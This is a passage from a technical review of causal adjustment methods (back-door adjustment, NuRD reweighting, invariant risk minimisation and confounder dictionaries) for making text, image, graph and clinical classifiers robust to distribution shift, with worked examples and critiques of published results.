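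The second natural test, in the 2018 paper, predicts the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets, with health care as the confounding topic. The correlation between topic and party drifted over time. Plain logistic regression had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.785 when the correlation was unchanged and 0.64 when it had shifted by 0.4. The adjusted model scored about 8 points higher at that larger shift.

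Adjustment can also hurt. When Landeiro and Culotta predicted the sentiment of Yelp reviews, adjusting for the reviewer's gender made the model slightly worse under a shift in the link between gender and sentiment. Gender was hard to infer from these reviews, with an F1 score of only 0.64. This means δ₁ in the formula for omitted variable bias is close to zero, so there is almost no bias to remove, but including gender still makes the model more likely to fit an association that changes under the shift.

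How strongly to adjust depends on how much shift the developer expects. The 2018 paper proposes drawing many artificial shifts from the training data and choosing the v with the highest value of

mean F1 − (1/λ) × standard deviation of F1

where a smaller λ gives more importance to stability. On the Twitter data, the default λ = 1 selected v = 10.

### When some confounder labels are wrong

Developers often have to guess the confounder, for example by inferring gender from a user's first name. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, measured the effect of wrong guesses by deliberately corrupting the gender labels of the Twitter users. With correct labels, adjustment raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85 on test data where the link between gender and city was weaker than in training. The benefit shrank as errors increased,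 and F1 varied more from one shift to another:

| Share of wrong gender labels | Standard deviation of F1 across shifts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.028 |
| 5% | 0.037 |
| 10% | 0.052 |
| 15% | 0.056 |
| 20% | 0.062 |

The cause is attenuation bias, in which random errors in a variable weaken its measured correlations with other variables. If half of the users are women and 20% of the gender labels are wrong, the correlation between recorded gender and city is only 0.6 times the true one. The model then gives the gender column too little weight and still gives some weight to the gender words.

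In the review example, suppose 20% of the reviews on each site carry the label of the other site. Of the 260 reviews that mention food and carry the airline label, 180 are really restaurant reviews, and 65% of the 260 are positive, compared with 30% when the labels are correct. Adjusting with the faulty labels gives 0.72 for reviews that mention food and 0.18 for the rest. The gap is 0.53, compared with 0.60 without adjustment and 0.20 with correct labels. Even with 5% of the labels wrong, the gap is 0.36. The errors have such a large effect here because a mention of food is a better clue to the site than the faulty label is, so x still predicts the site within each labelled group.

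*Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* (2024) states that using a proxy for the confounder in the back-door formula generally gives biased estimates of the causal effect. More data does not remove this bias, because it comes from the labels.

Landeiro and Culotta tried two fixes for the case where a separate classifier predicts z. One discards examples whose predicted z is uncertain. This made the estimated correlation accurate only when the confidence threshold was strict, and a 90% threshold removed about half of the training data.

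The other repair, correlation matching, first estimates the true correlation r between y and z from the observed correlation r′:

r = r′ √(1 + V_err / V_z)

V_err is the variance of the classifier's errors, measured on held-out data for which z is known. V_z is the variance of z, which the method estimates by subtracting V_err from the variance of the predicted labels. If 20% of the predicted labels are wrong and the groups are of equal size, V_err is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and V_z is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The square root is then 1.67, which exactly cancels the factor of 0.6.

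The method then changes individual predicted labels until their correlation with y is as close as possible to r. It is meant to change doubtful labels first, although the published steps sort the labels from most to least confident. The back-door algorithm runs on the corrected labels without further changes.

When the gender classifier had an F1 of 0.784, correlation matching cut the standard deviation of the location model's F1 from 0.064 to 0.021, while discarding uncertain examples cut it only to 0.061. At the most extreme shifts, F1 rose by 10 to 15 points and came close to the result with true gender labels. But matching depends on a reasonably good classifier for z. When the classifier's F1 was 0.557, matching raised the standard deviation from 0.072 to 0.124.

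The second task, predicting whether a Twitter user smokes, was harder, and no method scored much above 0.75. When the link between gender and smoking stayed the same, plain logistic regression beat adjustment by about 5 points, whether the adjustment used true gender or correlation matching. This loss, accepted in exchange for protection against a shift, was more than twice as large as in the first Twitter experiment.

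### Clinical notes from two sources

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) applied the algorithm to a setting closer to domain generalisation, with document source as the confounder. The dataset contains 2,528 notes on chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and 1,877 notes on intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. The task is to detect mentions of drug abuse, which appear in 41.1% of the Washington notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC notes. The difference probably reflects how researchers selected the notes, so a model that relies on it may fail when the selection changes.

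Ding and colleagues fixed the positive rates in the training data at 50% for Washington and 20% for MIMIC, a ratio of 0.4. In the test data, they varied this ratio and the share of notes from each source. The dataset had enough notes for 1,287 combinations, and they repeated each five times. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a model ranks every positive note above every negative one.

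When positive notes became much more common in MIMIC than in Washington, adjustment raised the area by 0.04 to 0.06 for models that used Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a text into a list of 384 numbers, and by 0.02 to 0.04 for models that used lists of words. When positive notes instead came even more heavily from Washington, adjustment lowered the area by 0.01 to 0.02 for both kinds of model.

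This asymmetry is expected from the formula. A shift towards Washington makes the source a better clue than it was in training, so a model that uses the clue benefits. Adjustment protects a model when the clue weakens or reverses, but loses this benefit when the clue grows stronger. A developer who knows the direction of a coming shift can therefore do better than one who adjusts by default.

The whole difference in these figures comes from including the source when fitting the model. The averaging step does not affect them. In a logistic regression with one weight per feature, the averaged prediction rises whenever the score from the text rises, so averaging cannot change the ranking of the notes.

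Four medical students assigned the labels by reading the notes, so adjustment would change nothing if x were the full text and the students always applied the same rules. But a list of words or a vector of 384 numbers loses part of what they read, and the source helps to predict the missing part. The gain from adjustment may therefore shrink as representations improve.

The same group partly tested this in a follow-up, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), which added representations from Llama 2, a family of large language models, and a second task with hate speech from two sources. They fitted a line to the area under the curve against the logarithm of the test ratio. A slope of zero means that performance does not depend on the shift. The table gives the slopes for data in which 48% of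 the clinical notes and 44% of the hate speech examples were positive.

| Representation | Clinical notes, unadjusted | Clinical notes, adjusted | Hate speech, unadjusted | Hate speech, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of words | −0.024 | −0.001 | −0.041 | −0.002 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.044 | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.013 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | −0.024 | 0.001 | −0.039 | −0.017 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | −0.027 | −0.003 | −0.040 | −0.021 |

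Without adjustment, the large models were about as sensitive to the shift as the word lists, and model size made little difference. Adjustment flattened every slope, but on hate speech it removed only about half of the slope for the largest model and nearly all of it for the word lists. A likely reason is that a word typical of one source has its own weight, which the penalty can shrink separately. Each number in a network's representation reflects many properties of the text, so shrinking its weight also removes information about the label. The word lists still usually performed worse than the network representations, with a lower area under the curve, especially on hate speech.

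### Reweighting the examples instead

The other direct route leaves the model alone and changes how much each training example counts. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the general recipe, which is to weight each example by the probability of its x and z in the target population, divided by their probability in the training data. For back-door adjustment, the target is a population with the same inputs and the same environments, but no association between them. The weight is therefore

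P(x) P(e) / P(x, e) = P(x) / P(x | e)

Multiplying the training distribution by this weight gives P(y | x, e) P(x) P(e). In the weighted data, x and e are independent, so P(y | x) equals the adjusted prediction, Σ_e P(y | x, e) P(e). A classifier that takes only x as input can learn this prediction directly from the observed labels. Training the average inside a network fails because the data still contain the association between x and e, which the weights remove.

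The probability of a whole image or text is hard to estimate, but by Bayes' rule the weight P(x) / P(x | e) equals P(e) / P(e | x), which requires only a classifier that predicts the environment from the input. In the review example, P(x) is 0.5 for both values of x, so these weights are half of the earlier ones, 1/P(x | e), and give the same result, 0.55.

If the classifier can identify the environment of every input, as it might from the marks a scanner leaves on an image, P(e | x) is 1 for every example, so all examples from an environment get the same weight and the association between x and e remains. This is a failure of overlap. Even where overlap holds, small strata make the weights unreliable.

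Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, use a different weight in their method, Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD):

p(y) / p(y | z)

NuRD's weights give the distribution p(y) p(z) p(x | y, z), where z is a nuisance such as the background of a photograph. The label and the nuisance are independent under this distribution, so cows and penguins, for example, would be equally likely to appear on grass. The back-door weights instead make the input independent of the environment.

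Back-door weights and NuRD's weights can give different answers. In the earlier X-ray example, a patient with a shadow has a 0.70 probability of disease under the back-door weights. NuRD weights each ill patient by 3 at hospital A, where the disease rate is 10%, and by 0.6 at hospital B, where it is 50%. This makes the rate 30% at both hospitals, and the probability becomes 0.79.

The better answer depends on what will change. NuRD assumes that p(y) and p(x | y, z) stay fixed while the link between y and z changes. If the hospitals' disease rates change in this way, with the overall rate still at 30%, then 0.79 remains correct. The back-door answer is correct if P(y | x, e) stays fixed and the input stops being informative about the environment.

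The experiments of Landeiro and Culotta with artificial shifts, and those of Ding and colleagues, fit NuRD's assumption better than the back-door formula's. Both groups created shifts by selecting examples according to y and z, which changes P(y | z) and leaves P(x | y, z) as it was. Their method copes because of a property of logistic regression. By Bayes' rule, the odds of y given x and z are

[P(x | y=1, z) / P(x | y=0, z)] × [P(y=1 | z) / P(y=0 | z)]

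The selection changes only the second factor, which doesn't involve x, so the weight γ_z can absorb the change while the word weights stay the same. This works if one set of word weights suits both groups.

Simple balancing aims for the same independence as NuRD's weights. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared 18 methods on the clinical notes, a second set of hospital records and the hate speech data. Positives were four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and the ratio was reversed in the test. Accuracy on the worst combination of source and label averaged 0.57 for ERM, 0.64 when they repeated examples from the rarer combinations and 0.65 when they discarded examples from the more common ones. No other method exceeded 0.62. Tan and colleagues recommend back-door adjustment for models that are sensitive to such shifts and include it in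 their software, but they left it out of their main comparison.

### When a feature mixes label and nuisance

Balancing does not always suffice. Once the label and the nuisance are independent, a feature that depends only on the nuisance no longer predicts the label, and the model has no reason to use it. A feature that depends on both still does. Puli and colleagues illustrate this with two measurements:

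x₁ = y − z + noise

x₂ = y + z + noise

In the balanced data, both measurements predict y, but x₁ is noisier, so the best predictor gives more weight to x₂. The contributions of the nuisance z then don't cancel, and the prediction depends on z. If z later tends to equal −2y, then x₂ tends to equal −y, which has the wrong sign. This change doesn't affect the sum x₁ + x₂ = 2y + noise, because z cancels.

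NuRD therefore also restricts the representation r(x) that the model may use. In the balanced distribution, z must provide no further information about y once r(x) is known. The predictor based on x₁ and x₂ violates this condition, because knowing z would allow the model to correct both measurements. Puli and colleagues prove that, however the link between label and nuisance changes, a predictor based on a representation that meets the condition has an average log-likelihood at least as high as one that ignores the input and reports the label frequencies. They also show that, if one permitted representation makes all the others redundant, a permitted representation that retains the most information about the label in the balanced data is the best for every such change.

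In practice, they train the model to maximise

E[log p(y | r(x))] − λ I([y, r(x)]; z)

on the weighted data. I is mutual information, which is zero only if the label and the representation are jointly independent of the nuisance. This is stricter than the condition in the theory, but it makes training easier, because it also rules out representations that contain only the nuisance. A second network estimates the mutual information by learning to distinguish real combinations of y, r(x) and z from combinations in which z comes from a different example.

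When the nuisance is an image, such as the border of a photograph, a large network trained to estimate p(y | z) can memorise the training set and assign a probability of 1 to every observed label. The weight p(y) / p(y | z) then equals p(y), and the association between the label and the nuisance remains. Puli and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data into parts and computing the weights for each part with a model trained on the others.

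NuRD was tested on a synthetic problem and three image tasks. In the image tasks, the nuisance matched the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The method received the colour of the brightest pixel for coloured digits, and the border of the image for the other two tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the version that uses weights.

| Task | ERM, training mixture | NuRD, training mixture | ERM, reversed | NuRD, reversed |
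|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic measurements | 84% | 71% | 39% | 58% |
| Coloured digits | 90% | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| Water birds and land birds | 91% | 85% | 66% | 83% |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 89% | 75% | 37% | 61% |

On the digits, NuRD reached the highest accuracy possible without using colour. On the birds, it came within 7 points of a model trained on data in which the background was unrelated to the species. It lost between 6 and 15 points of accuracy on the original mixture, far more than the 2 points in the first Twitter experiment, because here the nuisance was a much stronger clue to the label. These tests are extreme, since few real shifts reverse an association completely, and ERM is the only other method compared.

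The X-rays came from two hospital datasets. In training, one supplied 90% of the pneumonia cases and the other supplied 90% of the healthy cases. ERM was less accurate on the reversed data than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Puli and colleagues consider the accuracy of both methods too low for clinical use. The border of an X-ray shows no lung tissue, so it is safe to treat as a nuisance. But a scanner affects the whole image, and the weights can correct only for what can be inferred about the scanner from the border.

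## Replacing environments that were never recorded

The methods in the previous section need some record of the environment or the nuisance for each training example, even if it is only the border of an X-ray. Many datasets have no such record. A collection of baggage X-rays may not record which scanner took each image, and nobody lists every object that tends to appear beside a dining table. Researchers then put a substitute into the back-door formula, such as a short list of typical contexts, a label that a second network infers, or clusters of similar examples.

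### A dictionary of contexts

*Causal-LLaVA* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies why language models that accept images describe objects that aren't there. A model may mention chairs when a photograph shows only a table, because tables and chairs usually appeared together in training. Hu and colleagues treat the objects that usually appear together as the confounder z. They run an early version of the model on 5,000 sampled instances and average its internal features for each category of object. These averages form a confounder dictionary, a list of vectors z₁, …, z_K with one for each category.

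With a dictionary, the back-door formula becomes a finite sum:

P(y | do(x)) ≈ Σ_k P(y | x, z_k) P(z_k)

Computing the adjustment exactly requires a separate prediction for every entry. Hu and colleagues consider this too much computation for a large network, so they use the normalised weighted geometric mean, an approximation that needs only one prediction. They cite two earlier papers on images that use this approximation. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), which describes a network that writes captions, used it to average over the parts of an image that the network might attend to. *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (2020) applied it to back-door adjustment.

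### Moving the sum inside the softmax

A classifier computes a score s_y(x, z) for each label y, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_y(x, z) = exp(s_y(x, z)) / Σ_j exp(s_j(x, z))

The approximation takes four steps.

1. Start from the adjustment, which is an arithmetic mean of probabilities: Σ_z P(z) p_y(x, z).
2. Replace it with a weighted geometric mean: Π_z p_y(x, z)^P(z). Inserting the softmax gives exp(Σ_z P(z) s_y(x, z)), divided by a term that is the same for every label.
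3. Divide by the sum over all labels, so that the results add up to 1. The shared term cancels, which leaves softmax(Σ_z P(z) s(x, z)).
4. If the scores are linear in z, the average score equals the score at the average z. The result is softmax(s(x, z̄)), where z̄ = Σ_z P(z) z.

Step 3 is exact algebra. The error comes from step 2, where a geometric mean replaces an arithmetic one, and from step 4 if the scores are not linear in z.

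In the example of the airline and restaurant reviews, 30% and 80% of the reviews that mention food are positive, and the adjusted value is 0.55. The normalised geometric mean is

√(0.3 × 0.8) / (√(0.3 × 0.8) + √(0.7 × 0.2)) = 0.57

For the other reviews, the approximation gives 0.29 instead of 0.35. The gap between the two groups is 0.28, compared with 0.20 for the exact adjustment and 0.60 without adjustment. The approximation removes most of the confounding, so it is reasonable here. It gets worse when the label is nearly certain in one stratum. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, the arithmetic mean is 0.745 and the geometric version is 0.91.

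With two labels and a modest spread of scores, the exact adjustment differs from the approximation p by about

½ p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) V

where V is the variance of the score difference between the two labels across the values of z. The approximation is exact if V is zero. But then the prediction doesn't depend on z, and the adjustment changes nothing anyway. It can also be exact by symmetry, as with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 in strata of equal weight.

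A bigger problem than these errors is that z̄ is the same vector for every image if the weights are P(z). The score s(x, z̄) is then a function of x alone, which an ordinary network could also learn. If the score is a sum of one part that depends on x and one that depends on z, the dictionary only adds a constant to each label's score, as almost every classifier already does. Training this network on the observed labels leads to the ordinary conditional P(y | x), for the same reason that training an average inside a network does.

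Hu and colleagues use attention instead of a fixed vector. The network compares x with every entry in the dictionary and averages the entries, weighted by how well they match x. They present this as an estimate of the average over z and count it as an advantage that the estimate varies with the input. However, the weight P(z) in the back-door formula must not vary with the input. Weights that favour the contexts most typical of x act as P(z | x), and replacing P(z) with P(z | x) in the exact formula gives the ordinary conditional.

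The measured benefit was mostly small. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 33.0% to 30.9% for one 7-billion-parameter model, and from 52.1% to 51.4% for a newer one. On a visual perception benchmark, a 13-billion-parameter model's score rose by 22.6%, while the newer model's rose by 0.9%.

### Subtracting context from a driving model

In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply a dictionary to a network that plans a car's path from camera images. They worry that such a network may learn to slow down at every intersection because other cars often brake there in the training data. They run an existing driving model over the training set, collect its internal features for objects, map elements and other road users, and cluster each type of feature with k-means++. The cluster centres form three dictionaries with 10, 3 and 6 entries, which stay fixed while a new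 network trains from scratch.

One module corrects the scores for object and map classes:

corrected scores = original scores − λ × estimated context bias

The estimated bias is an attention-weighted average over the dictionary, and the network learns a separate λ for each class. A second module makes a similar subtraction from the features passed between the network's stages, and a learned gate controls how much it removes.

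Tang and colleagues derive the subtraction from the geometric mean. They assume that a score is the sum of a causal part, which depends on the object, and a spurious part, which depends on the context. Their adjusted prediction is then

softmax(causal part + average spurious part)

They also assume that an ordinary model's scores equal the causal part plus the average spurious part, and then subtract the average spurious part. But if the adjusted prediction and the ordinary model's scores both equal that sum, the ordinary model already gives the adjusted prediction, and the subtraction moves the result away from it. They describe the derivation as a tractable approximation, not as a proof that the causal effect can be identified.

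The dictionary also may not contain contexts. Tang and colleagues chose ten object entries because the dataset has ten object categories. Clusters of object features may well correspond to the objects themselves, and then the subtraction removes part of what the network needs to recognise a pedestrian. Tang and colleagues freeze the dictionary so that training can't make the subtraction trivial by shrinking the entries to zero. But training can still shrink λ or close the gate, because the loss is the same as the original model's.

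On the nuScenes driving dataset, the dictionary model reduced the average distance between planned and actual positions from 0.74 to 0.54 metres, and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. A model called ORION had a lower distance error, 0.34 metres, in Tang and colleagues' table, although they call 0.54 the lowest of all the methods compared. The dictionary model also did better than the original model in two simulators that it had not trained on, completing 19.4% of the routes in one of them, compared with 14.2% for the original.

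The car's speed reading was corrupted to test whether the network relied on it as a shortcut. With the speed set to zero, the error was 4.80 metres for the new model and 6.94 for the original. Both were about nine times the model's normal error, so the new model relied on speed almost as much as the original. The models differed clearly only at an unrealistic reading of 100 metres per second, which increased the new model's error elevenfold and the original's 25-fold.

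### Averaging the predictions themselves

A dictionary of a few dozen entries doesn't need the geometric mean. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis*, classify photographs of skin lesions, in which artefacts of the imaging can become shortcuts. One branch of their network extracts a feature c that is meant to describe the lesion, and another extracts a feature s for everything else. The network also learns 50 prototypes of s. To make a prediction, it combines c with each prototype and averages the results:

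(1/50) Σ_m softmax(F(c, s_m))

Jia and colleagues say they use the normalised geometric mean, but this formula is the ordinary arithmetic mean of probabilities. It avoids the error in step 2 of the derivation and uses weights that don't depend on the image. Of the dictionary methods described here, it comes closest to the back-door formula. But its weights are equal, so they match P(s) only if every prototype is equally common.

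The average may not remove confounding, for two reasons. First, the method applies the training loss to the averaged prediction, so with enough data the average converges to P(y | c), the ordinary conditional for the lesion feature. Second, a penalty pushes the mutual information between c and s towards zero. If the penalty succeeds, c and s are independent, so P(s | c) equals P(s) and the adjustment has no effect.

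Leaving out the averaging step nevertheless lowered balanced accuracy, which gives each diagnosis equal weight, by 3.5 to 4 points on three datasets, and leaving out the independence penalty lowered it by 5.3 to 6 points. The test images came from the same datasets as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works at a new clinic. An adjustment that removes a useful clue should lower accuracy on data like the training data. Since averaging over 50 variants raised it, the averaging seems to help in some other way, perhaps by making the predictions less erratic.

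### Which weights the methods use

*CURVE* (Liang, Du and colleagues, 2026) predicts collisions from a graph of road users and the relations between them. Its network learns a set of prototypes c_k for the surroundings and computes the average Σ_k P(c_k | r) c_k for each relation r, so the weights depend on the input even in the written formula. The method then adds the estimated bias to the relation's features, whereas Tang and colleagues subtract theirs. Both groups say they are correcting the same kind of bias. Since a network can learn the sign of whatever it computes before the addition, the choice may make little practical difference, but the back-door formula can't be the reason for both adding and subtracting.

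Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*, split an image into versions that show its colour, texture and shape. For the colour version x_c and its confounder z_c, they write

P(y | do(x_c)) = Σ P(y | x_c, z_c) P(z_c | x_c)

By the law of total probability, the right-hand side of the formula is the ordinary conditional P(y | x_c), although the left-hand side has a do-operator. The paper's program instead changes image properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, averages the predictions for the altered images with equal weights, and also learns how much importance to give each alteration. This is data augmentation, which can be justified without the formula.

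On PACS, the benchmark of four image styles, their method averaged 87.7% accuracy on the style left out of training, compared with 87.0% for the best competitor. On Office-Home, a similar benchmark of everyday objects, the figures were 67.8% and 67.1%.

The table compares the weights in each paper's formula with those in its network.

| Method | What replaces the confounder | Weights in the formula | Weights in the network |
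|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Average features of object categories | P(z), assumed uniform | Depend on the input |
| Tang and colleagues | Cluster centres of features | P(z) | Depend on the input |
| Jia and colleagues | Learned prototypes | P(z) | Equal |
| Liang and colleagues | Learned prototypes | P(z given x) | Depend on the input |
| Tao and colleagues | Altered images | P(z given x) | Equal in one step, learned in another |

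Attention weights are similarity scores that the network adjusts to lower its loss, and they are not accurate estimates of P(z | x) either. Methods with input-dependent weights therefore do not compute the adjusted prediction, nor do they compute the ordinary conditional term by term. Training on observed labels does, however, bring their output closer to the ordinary conditional.

### When the input determines the confounder

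Both Hu and colleagues and Tang and colleagues say they approximate the sum to reduce computation. But Jia and colleagues' method shows that a sum over 10 or 50 entries takes little computation if only the last layers of the network need to be repeated. A harder problem is that the data may contain no evidence about some terms.

In *TAPB*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predict whether a drug molecule binds to a target, usually a protein. In a common dataset, most targets have almost only positive or almost only negative examples, so a model can score well by memorising the usual answer for each target. To test for this, they replaced the drug's features with random numbers. The internal features of two existing models still separated many positive examples from negative ones, but most of this separation disappeared when they randomised the target's features instead.

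Lin and colleagues define a target's prior tendency as the share of positive labels among its training examples and treat it as the confounder z. Their method represents z with a dictionary and adjusts for it to estimate P(y | drug, do(target)). They call the adjustment theoretically exact.

Even if the formula is exact for the assumed causal graph, the data aren't enough to estimate all its terms. Each target has a single prior tendency. If 95% of a target's examples are positive, there are no examples of that target with a tendency of 10%, so overlap fails completely and there is no data for estimating P(y | drug, target, z = 0.1). A network will still output a value for it, but that value depends on how the network extrapolates. The prior tendency is also calculated from the labels, so it is odd to treat it as one of their causes.

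During training, the method also deletes 70% of each target's amino acids at random and changes 20%, which may help with overlap. This makes different targets harder to tell apart, so similar inputs can come with different prior tendencies. However, it also leaves less information in the input about how the target binds.

### An environment that a second network infers

In *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention*, Wu, Nie and colleagues (2024) train a second network to assign each example to a pseudo-environment, instead of building a dictionary. Their method, CaNet, makes predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social network. The input G for a user consists of that user's features and those of nearby users. In their example, CaNet predicts whether someone likes basketball. Having friends who love sports helps predict this everywhere, while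 having young friends helps at a university but not on LinkedIn.

CaNet has two parts. An estimator q(e | G) assigns probabilities to K pseudo-environments, and a predictor p(y | G, e) uses a different mixture of its K branches depending on the assignment. Wu and colleagues choose a uniform prior, p₀(e) = 1/K. Their target is the adjusted log-probability

log Σ_e p(y | G, e) p₀(e)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(e | G) turns the sum into an average over q. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so the target is at least

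Σ_e q(e | G) log p(y | G, e) − KL(q(e | G) ‖ p₀(e))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the estimator's probabilities are from the uniform prior. CaNet is trained to maximise this lower bound, with an adjustable weight on the KL term. Wu and colleagues reason that intervening on G would make the environment independent of G, and that the KL term imitates this by penalising the estimator's dependence on G.

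The estimator takes G but not y as input, so once G is known, the inferred e carries no further information about the label. The best prediction in every branch is therefore P(y | G). The KL term is best when q is uniform, and both conditions can hold at once, so the bound on observed data is maximized by the ordinary conditional combined with a pseudo-environment drawn uniformly at random. In the review example, 75% of the reviews that mention food are positive whichever group the estimator puts them in, so every branch would learn 0.75.

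The KL term can't prevent this, because it makes an invented label independent of the input but leaves the association between the input and the real environment in the data. A label independent of G also can't represent a confounder, which by definition influences G.

The experimental results were much more favourable than we would expect from this analysis. The table shows results for a standard graph network. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for Twitch, which uses the area under the ROC curve (a ranking score where 50 is chance).

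| Dataset and shift | ERM, new data | Best competitor, new data | CaNet, new data | ERM, familiar data | CaNet, familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, artificial features | 74.3 | 92.8 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 97.9 |
| Citeseer, artificial features | 74.9 | 77.3 | 94.6 | 85.8 | 95.2 |
| Pubmed, artificial features | 81.4 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 97.4 |
| Arxiv, papers from 2018 to 2020 | 45.8 | 46.2 | 56.3 | 59.9 | 61.4 |
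| Twitch, English-language users | 63.2 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 75.4 | 75.1 |

In the first three rows, Wu and colleagues created the shift by adding features that a random network had computed from the label and a domain number. CaNet also gained 3 to 9 points on familiar data in those rows, which suggests that it is simply a stronger model for these tasks. On Arxiv, the training papers date from 2005 to 2014, and CaNet gained only 1.5 points on other papers from those years but more than 10 on the newest ones. General strength doesn't explain that difference, which is good evidence that CaNet is more robust to that shift.

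An ablation suggests that the robustness doesn't come from the back-door weights. Wu and colleagues replaced the estimator with a plain average over the K branches. This average is closer to the back-door formula because its weights don't depend on the input, but it lowered accuracy on Arxiv. Removing the KL term also lowered accuracy. The best results came from weights that depend on the input, with the KL term discouraging them from concentrating too heavily on a few branches.

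### Invariant risk minimisation

Pseudo-environments can also serve invariant risk minimisation (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues' method, which doesn't average over environments at all. With Φ for the feature, w for the single classifier that has to be optimal in every environment, and R_e for the average loss in environment e, the problem is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also minimise R_e(w ∘ Φ) in each environment separately

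In the regression example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. If the feature contains both variables, the best weight for X₂ is 10/11 in one environment and 20/21 in the other, so no single classifier is optimal in both. If it contains only X₁, the best weight for X₁ is 1 in both. IRM therefore selects X₁, even though X₂ would give a lower loss on the training data.

The constraint is hard to enforce for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. Multiply all the scores by a number c and measure how quickly the loss in each environment changes at c = 1:

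penalty = Σ_e (∂R_e(c · w ∘ Φ) / ∂c at c = 1)²

If the classifier is optimal in an environment, rescaling its scores can't reduce the loss there, so that environment's penalty term is zero. But the term can also be zero when rescaling doesn't help and some other change to the classifier would reduce the loss. The penalty imposes only one condition per environment on a network with millions of weights, so its strength depends on how many environments there are and how much they differ.

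### Clusters of luggage

*CRaFT-XDet* (Hossain, Mahin and colleagues, 2026) combines IRM with the back-door formula to find prohibited items in X-ray images of baggage. Scanners differ, and a detector may learn the usual clutter around a weapon instead of the weapon. The images have no scanner labels, so the method masks the objects that a detector has found, extracts features from the remaining background and groups these features with k-means clustering. Each cluster becomes a pseudo-environment.

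Their causal graph has six variables: scanner S, appearance A, background clutter B, material M, X-ray signal X and output Y. The arrows are

S → A → X ← M, B → X → Y, S → B

Hossain and colleagues describe the background, B, as a confounder and adjust for it. But in their graph the only arrow into the output, Y, comes from the signal, X. B therefore affects Y only through X, so there is no back-door path from X to Y, and P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X). They write their formula for X_obj, the object's part of the signal. X_obj could have a back-door path through B, but it doesn't appear in the graph.

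The method adds a training objective with three terms:

- the average of the losses in the pseudo-environments, with equal weight for each;
- the IRM penalty;
- a "background marginalisation" term, Σ_k P(B = k) L_k, where L_k is the average loss in background cluster k and P(B = k) is the cluster's share of the images.

Hossain and colleagues present the last term as a direct approximation of the back-door sum. It is in fact the ordinary pooled loss. If cluster k contains n_k of the n images, then

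Σ_k (n_k / n) × (1/n_k) Σ_{i in k} ℓ_i = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ_i

For example, suppose 800 images have an average loss of 0.2 and another 200 have an average loss of 0.7. The weighted sum is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30, which is also the average over all 1,000 images. The two are equal however the images are divided into clusters, even at random.

The back-door formula averages predictions for the same x over different backgrounds, but the marginalisation term averages losses over the images in each cluster, so every object keeps its usual background. An adjustment would have to weight each image by P(x) / P(x | k), as in the previous section. The proof of Hossain and colleagues' theorem that the detector converges to the adjusted prediction fails because it treats the two averages as the same.

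The remaining term is the IRM penalty. The clusters are calculated from the image, so the cluster adds no information once the image is known, and P(y | x, cluster) equals P(y | x). A classifier that has learned P(y | x) is already optimal in every cluster, and for the usual cross-entropy loss its penalty is zero, however much it relies on the background. With enough data and a flexible network, P(y | x) therefore minimizes all three terms. Real scanner labels could be different, because two scanners might produce similar images for which the right prediction differs.

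The penalty can still influence a network that hasn't reached this minimum, but it's uncertain in which direction. If a feature leaves out the background, the best classifier may differ between clusters. The network can remove this difference by finding a better feature of the object, or by encoding the background so that the cluster adds no further information. Hossain and colleagues' proof assumes that the second solution is impossible.

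They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), which summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many false alarms it raises. These results are for SIXray, the dataset they used for training:

| Version | mAP |
|---|---|
| Standard detector | 0.877 |
| Standard detector with the new objective | 0.920 |
| Full system without the new objective | 0.928 |
| Full system | 0.939 |

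The new objective raised mAP by 0.043 on its own, but by only 0.011 when combined with the system's other additions. Hossain and colleagues didn't remove the IRM penalty and the marginalisation term separately, so their results don't show which one helped. Performance hardly changed between 5 and 10 clusters. Training and test images came from a random split of the same collection, so the test measured ordinary accuracy, not robustness to new scanners.

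To test the trained system on new scanners, they applied it to two other datasets without further training. It scored 0.885 on OPIXray and 0.817 on HiXray, slightly above the 0.871 and 0.810 of a competitor that had trained on each of those datasets. This is a strong result for the system as a whole, but they give no scores on these datasets for the standard detector or for the system without the new objective, so readers can't tell how much of the transfer comes from the causal part. On a stricter version of the measure, which requires more accurate boxes around the objects, the system's score fell from 0.802 on SIXray to 0.420 and 0.495 on the new datasets.

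### What pooled data cannot reveal

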